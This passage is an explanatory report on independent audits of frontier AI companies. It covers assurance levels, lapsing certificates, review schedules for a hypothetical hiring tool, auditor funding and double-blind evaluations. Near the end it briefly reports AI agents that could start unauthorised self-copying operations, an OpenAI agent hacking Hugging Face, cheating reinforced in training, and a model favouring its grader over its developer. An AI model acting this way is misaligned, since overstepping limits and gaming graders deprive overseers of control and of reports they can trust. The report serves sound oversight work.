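Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. He later founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that campaigns for independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The 48 authors also include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test AI systems or other products and could gain work if audits became routine.

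The proposed audit covers a whole company, including its computing hardware, its decision-making and the models that only its staff use. An accurate audit of a single product can still mislead, because the auditor might test different settings from the ones customers get, or test a well-behaved public chatbot while employees use a more powerful model with wider permissions.

The scheme leaves out companies that only build on someone else's model, such as the maker of the hiring tool in the running example. According to the proposal, an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

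### Four levels of assurance

At the lowest AI Assurance Level, the auditor trusts much of what the company says, while at the highest the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat. The proposal gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
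| 2: moderate | Months at least; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Careless practice; test results picked because they look good | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to every model, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
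| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs on all infrastructure; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The difference between levels 1 and 2 would have mattered for GPT-4o in April 2025. A level 1 auditor would have relied on OpenAI's own account of its tests, which looked good. A level 2 auditor would have read release checklists and records of internal warnings and interviewed staff in several departments, and so might have learned that testers felt the model was slightly "off".

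Level 2 auditors also repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they are examining is the one customers use. They can do this check with statistical comparisons like those in the section on detecting unrecorded changes.

Only level 1 was achievable when the proposal came out. The proposal describes METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first audits at that level. It projected that, with further investment, level 2 would become feasible by mid-2026, level 3 perhaps in early 2027 and level 4 perhaps in late 2027. It recommends level 1 as the minimum for all developers of frontier models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

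### Matching reviews to the speed of change

A company's safety culture changes slowly and its server settings can change several times a day, so a single audit date cannot suit both. The proposal combines three rhythms:

- **Periodic deep review**, once or twice a year, of slow-moving matters such as governance, security and the rules for approving a release.
- **Event-triggered review** of a training run, a new release, further training or a serious incident.
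- **Automated monitoring** of fast-moving matters such as settings and the model's answers, with an alarm when they depart from what the auditor certified.

Anthropic's server faults of August 2025 show why the fast checks are necessary. The wrong setting that put Thai characters into English answers lasted eight days, so a yearly reviewer would have found it only in the records, if at all. Automated monitoring would be just as unlikely to catch a weak approval process, because a person has to read the approvals and ask why nobody answered an objection.

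The authors would also adjust the timing for the size of the risk, the uncertainty and the level of assurance the audit is meant to provide.

### Findings that lapse

Most certificates expire on a fixed date. Under the proposal, a finding also lapses when the conditions behind it no longer hold. Each certificate lists those conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and defines which changes require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certificate drops to a lower status until the auditor has reviewed the change.

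In aviation's version of this rule, an organisation that no longer meets the requirements after a change must apply to amend its approval. AI systems change far more often than airlines do, so the wording of the conditions matters more.

Suppose the hiring tool's maker releases 200 updates a year, and an auditor's certificate is valid only for the exact version tested. Each certificate would last less than two days on average, and customers would soon ignore it. If the certificate instead stayed valid as long as there was "no material change", the maker would decide when it lapsed.

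A condition based on test results avoids both problems. The certificate could remain valid as long as each listed group's pass rate on a fixed set of 1,000 applications stayed within 3 percentage points of its rate under the version the auditor examined. Software could check this before every release. The February instruction, which cut the pass rate for people with career breaks by 12 points in the invented rerun, would have ended the certificate at once, but only if they were a listed group.

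An AI system can keep running after its certificate lapses. The proposal includes a public tracker that would show each company's current audit conclusions. An employer could also require by contract that the maker restore the last certified version within a day.

### An invented calendar for 200 updates

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains no example schedule for a product like the hiring tool. The schedule below is an illustration, and all its numbers are assumptions.

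The engineer who makes an update proposes a class for it. The release software then runs the fixed set of applications through the old and new versions, and raises the class if any group's results shift too far. It also raises the class if the update changes the model or a safety filter. The maker can raise an update's class but needs the outside reviewer's agreement to lower it.

| Class | Examples | Updates a year | What the reviewer does |
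|---|---|---|---|
| Major | A new model from the supplier; retraining | 8 | Examines the evidence before release |
| Moderate | A new instruction about how to score experience | 32 | Receives the record and test results on the day of release |
| Routine | A software patch; clearer wording on a settings page | 160 | Checks a random sample every quarter |

The maker could release an urgent repair before its review. The reviewer sees 40 updates at once and has to judge from a sample whether the maker graded the other 160 correctly.

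Suppose that 10 of the 200 updates (5%) deserved a closer look but ended up in the routine class. The number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them depends on the size of the log:

1. In a very large log with the same error rate, each check has a 95% chance of missing. The chance that *n* checks all miss is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 59 checks.
2. In a log of 200, the reviewer never draws the same entry twice, so every miss makes the next draw slightly more likely to succeed. The chance of missing all ten in 51 draws is 149/200 × 148/199 × … × 140/191, or 4.9%, so 51 checks are enough.
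3. The reviewer has already seen the 40 higher-class updates, and all ten mistakes are among the other 160. Drawing only from those reduces the number to 41, or about ten a quarter.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every misfiled update they check. If the record contains so little detail that the reviewer spots only half of them, the chance of finding at least one with 41 checks falls from 95% to about 75%. The reviewer should therefore rerun some tests as well as read the entries.

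A sample of 41 would contain two or three of the ten mistakes on average. The sample shows whether the sorting works, but it does not make each routine update safe. A reviewer who finds a mistake should look at every update that touched the same part of the tool.

### How long a fault waits

If a fault is equally likely to begin on any day, the average time until the next review is half the interval between reviews. That is about 46 days with quarterly reviews and half a year with yearly ones. If 200 people apply each week, the faulty tool would score an average of about 1,300 applicants before a quarterly review and about 5,200 before a yearly one. Both figures assume that the review always finds the fault.

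The February instruction went live on the 11th. A quarterly review on 31 March would have come 48 days later, and a yearly review on 31 December 323 days later. The employer rejected the applicant in the running example on 9 March, so neither review would have come in time to help her. The automatic test would have moved the instruction into a higher class before release if it had checked results for people with career breaks separately.

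The slower reviews are still necessary because someone has to check whether the automatic test covers the right groups. The quarterly sample can show that the sorting rules are too loose. Once a year, the reviewer can interview staff and compare the current tool with the last fully examined version. That comparison would expose small losses that had built up.

### What counts as a material change

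The proposal acknowledges that there is no agreed threshold for how large a change in an AI system should cancel a certificate. Unlike a bank's capital, an AI system's behaviour has no single measure. Any threshold would also depend on a sound test, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

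The lack of a general measure is less serious for one product with one purpose. The hiring tool's maker and reviewer can agree on several measures before the year begins. They will set some thresholds badly, but they can correct these using the quarterly sample, since each misfiled update shows where a rule was too loose.

This would work less well for a general-purpose model because it has so many uses. The hiring tool's maker would still have to test every new model itself, regardless of what the supplier's auditor had certified.

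### Who should audit and who should pay

Companies now usually choose their own assessors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about AI safety rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several rules to prevent bias. Payment must not depend on the audit's result, lead auditors may not own shares in the company they audit, and people who move between an AI company and an auditor should wait before doing work that involves their former employer. An audit firm should also avoid depending on a single client. Other industries often limit one client's share to 10% or 15% of the firm's fees, but a specialist AI auditor might need a higher limit because there are so few leading AI companies.

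None of this removes the hope of being hired again. X replaced the auditor that had criticised its risk management, and other auditors will have noticed. The authors therefore want research into other ways of paying, including:

- insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk
- a fund run by a regulator
- a levy on the whole industry
- large customers in regulated fields

They do not choose among these, but they want progress on the question by the end of 2026. They insist that someone other than the audited company pay for level 3.

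Insurers seem a poor choice for hiring tools. An insurer cares about losses it may have to cover, and a rejected applicant who never learns why will never make a claim. A better rule may be the one Brundage raised in August, that "auditees can pay but not select" (quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). A regulator could assign an auditor from an approved list at a fixed fee, so that an employer or toolmaker could not reward a lenient firm with more work. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators and protect their independence.

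The government could also do the audits itself. The authors prefer private auditors under public supervision, because they doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they do not want one institution to hold too much power over AI. The argument about specialists is not conclusive, since by the authors' own figures the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, several times as many people as Apollo Research employs in total. Shanklin (2026) reported in November, in *New York will independently test AI models*, that New York plans to have its state research centre test AI models.

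Private auditors need supervision too. The proposal includes a body modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw the credentials of bad auditors. It could also give a second auditor the same access and check whether the two reached the same conclusion. When discussing the White House's AI accord in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) also asks who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably benefit from strict accreditation.

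### Too few auditors

The proposal estimated at the end of 2025 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) also describes outside evaluators as short of resources and often unable to see much of how companies develop their models.

Universities are the largest untapped source of people with the right skills, so the authors suggest training academics to work on audits part-time. Specialists in biology or computer security could work as subcontractors under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit. Some audit firms may avoid the riskiest clients for fear of lawsuits, because a critical report could cut a company's market value by billions. The authors propose narrow legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted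 practice.

States have begun with rules about who may audit AI systems. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that California has created a registry of AI auditors and banned unregistered firms from selling AI audits, while Virginia is studying a licence. Registration may keep out bad auditors, but it does not train new ones, and a slow registry could worsen the shortage of auditors at first.

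The shortage is probably milder for hiring tools. Comparing pass rates requires statistics and some knowledge of employment law, and New York's yearly audits have already created a market for both.

### Secrets on both sides

Companies fear that an auditor will leak their models or trade secrets. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees the questions can train its model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect auditors' secrets particularly poorly.

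In August 2026, AVERI, Google and several partners tried a "double-blind" test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial Google model. Both sides approved the software that would run in a protected area of a processor. The model's weights and the encrypted questions were then loaded into that area, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that AVERI never saw the weights and Google never saw the questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that an earlier trial, in 2024, used only a public model and public data.

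MINT Research lists gaps in the pilot. Some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection. Google's own services also signed and verified the proof of what the hardware was running, so AVERI had to trust Google for that step. The added computing cost was under 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code reviews. Repeating the test after an update should therefore be much cheaper than the first run, which would suit event-triggered reviews.

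AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, so the public learned nothing about how safe the model was. The method also protects only tests of a model, so an auditor who needs to read approvals and interview engineers still has to rely on confidentiality agreements and supervised access.

### Cost and box-ticking

For a company with $3 million in annual revenue, even a level 1 audit would cost 10% to 20% of that revenue. The proposal acknowledges that some startups might abandon a product rather than pay for an audit. It mostly avoids this problem by covering only developers of frontier models.

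The calendar for the hiring tool would cost less. It would take about 65 days of review, or just under $100,000 at $1,500 a day, if the reviewer spends three days on each major update, half a day on each moderate one, two hours on each sampled one and 15 days on the yearly review. A maker with 200 customers could recover that by charging each of them about $500 a year. A maker with ten customers would find this much harder, although a small maker probably releases fewer updates.

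If reviewers charge by the update, a company can save money by bundling ten changes into one release, which makes it harder to find the cause when something goes wrong. The log should therefore list each change in a release separately, and the reviewer should charge by the number of changes.

Any fixed procedure also encourages companies to meet its requirements without serving its purpose. A hiring company could learn which 1,000 applications the release test uses and adjust its tool until it did well on them. The proposed solution is to keep the goals fixed and let auditors choose their own methods, including attempts to break the system. For the hiring tool, the reviewer could keep some of the test applications secret and replace them every quarter. But relying on expert judgement makes audits harder to compare and gives companies more reason to look for an auditor whose judgement they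 like.

### What companies and states have tried since

Brundage, AVERI's founder, explained in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute was not trying to become the industry's auditor, though it planned some pilots. METR ran the broadest company-level trial so far. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running copies of themselves without permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but could not make it hard to shut down.

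The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact their own information, and any of them could have left silently before agreeing to its release. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant, and said that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its choices. It said the pilot was not designed for "robust accountability".

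For risks from misaligned AI, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls repeated assessments of a whole company much more promising than a review of one model at its release. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. Its first report covered one month and warned that the risk would probably grow within months. Readers therefore know that the finding will become outdated, but it does not formally expire.

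An event-triggered review took place that summer after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research reports that the scope the researchers agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI's own analysis found that complex cheating had increased during an earlier training run and that training had then reinforced it. The researchers could therefore establish what the agents did, but could not check the history of changes that had made this behaviour likely.

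Apollo Research had argued in July for outside assessments of training itself. Assessors would see intermediate versions of a model and a record of every change to the data or training tasks during a run, including what the developer noticed and how it responded. In one of Apollo's tests, an early version of an OpenAI model put its grader's preferences above its developer's 40% of the time, and a later version from the same run did so 87% of the time. An audit of only the final model cannot show when such a shift began. Apollo hopes to carry out these assessments, so it has a stake in the proposal.

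Illinois has gone furthest towards making audits compulsory. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that the governor signed the state's law on 6 July. From January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. Like California's SB 53, the law also requires developers to publish their own transparency reports before deploying a new or modified frontier model, but the next independent audit may be almost a year away.
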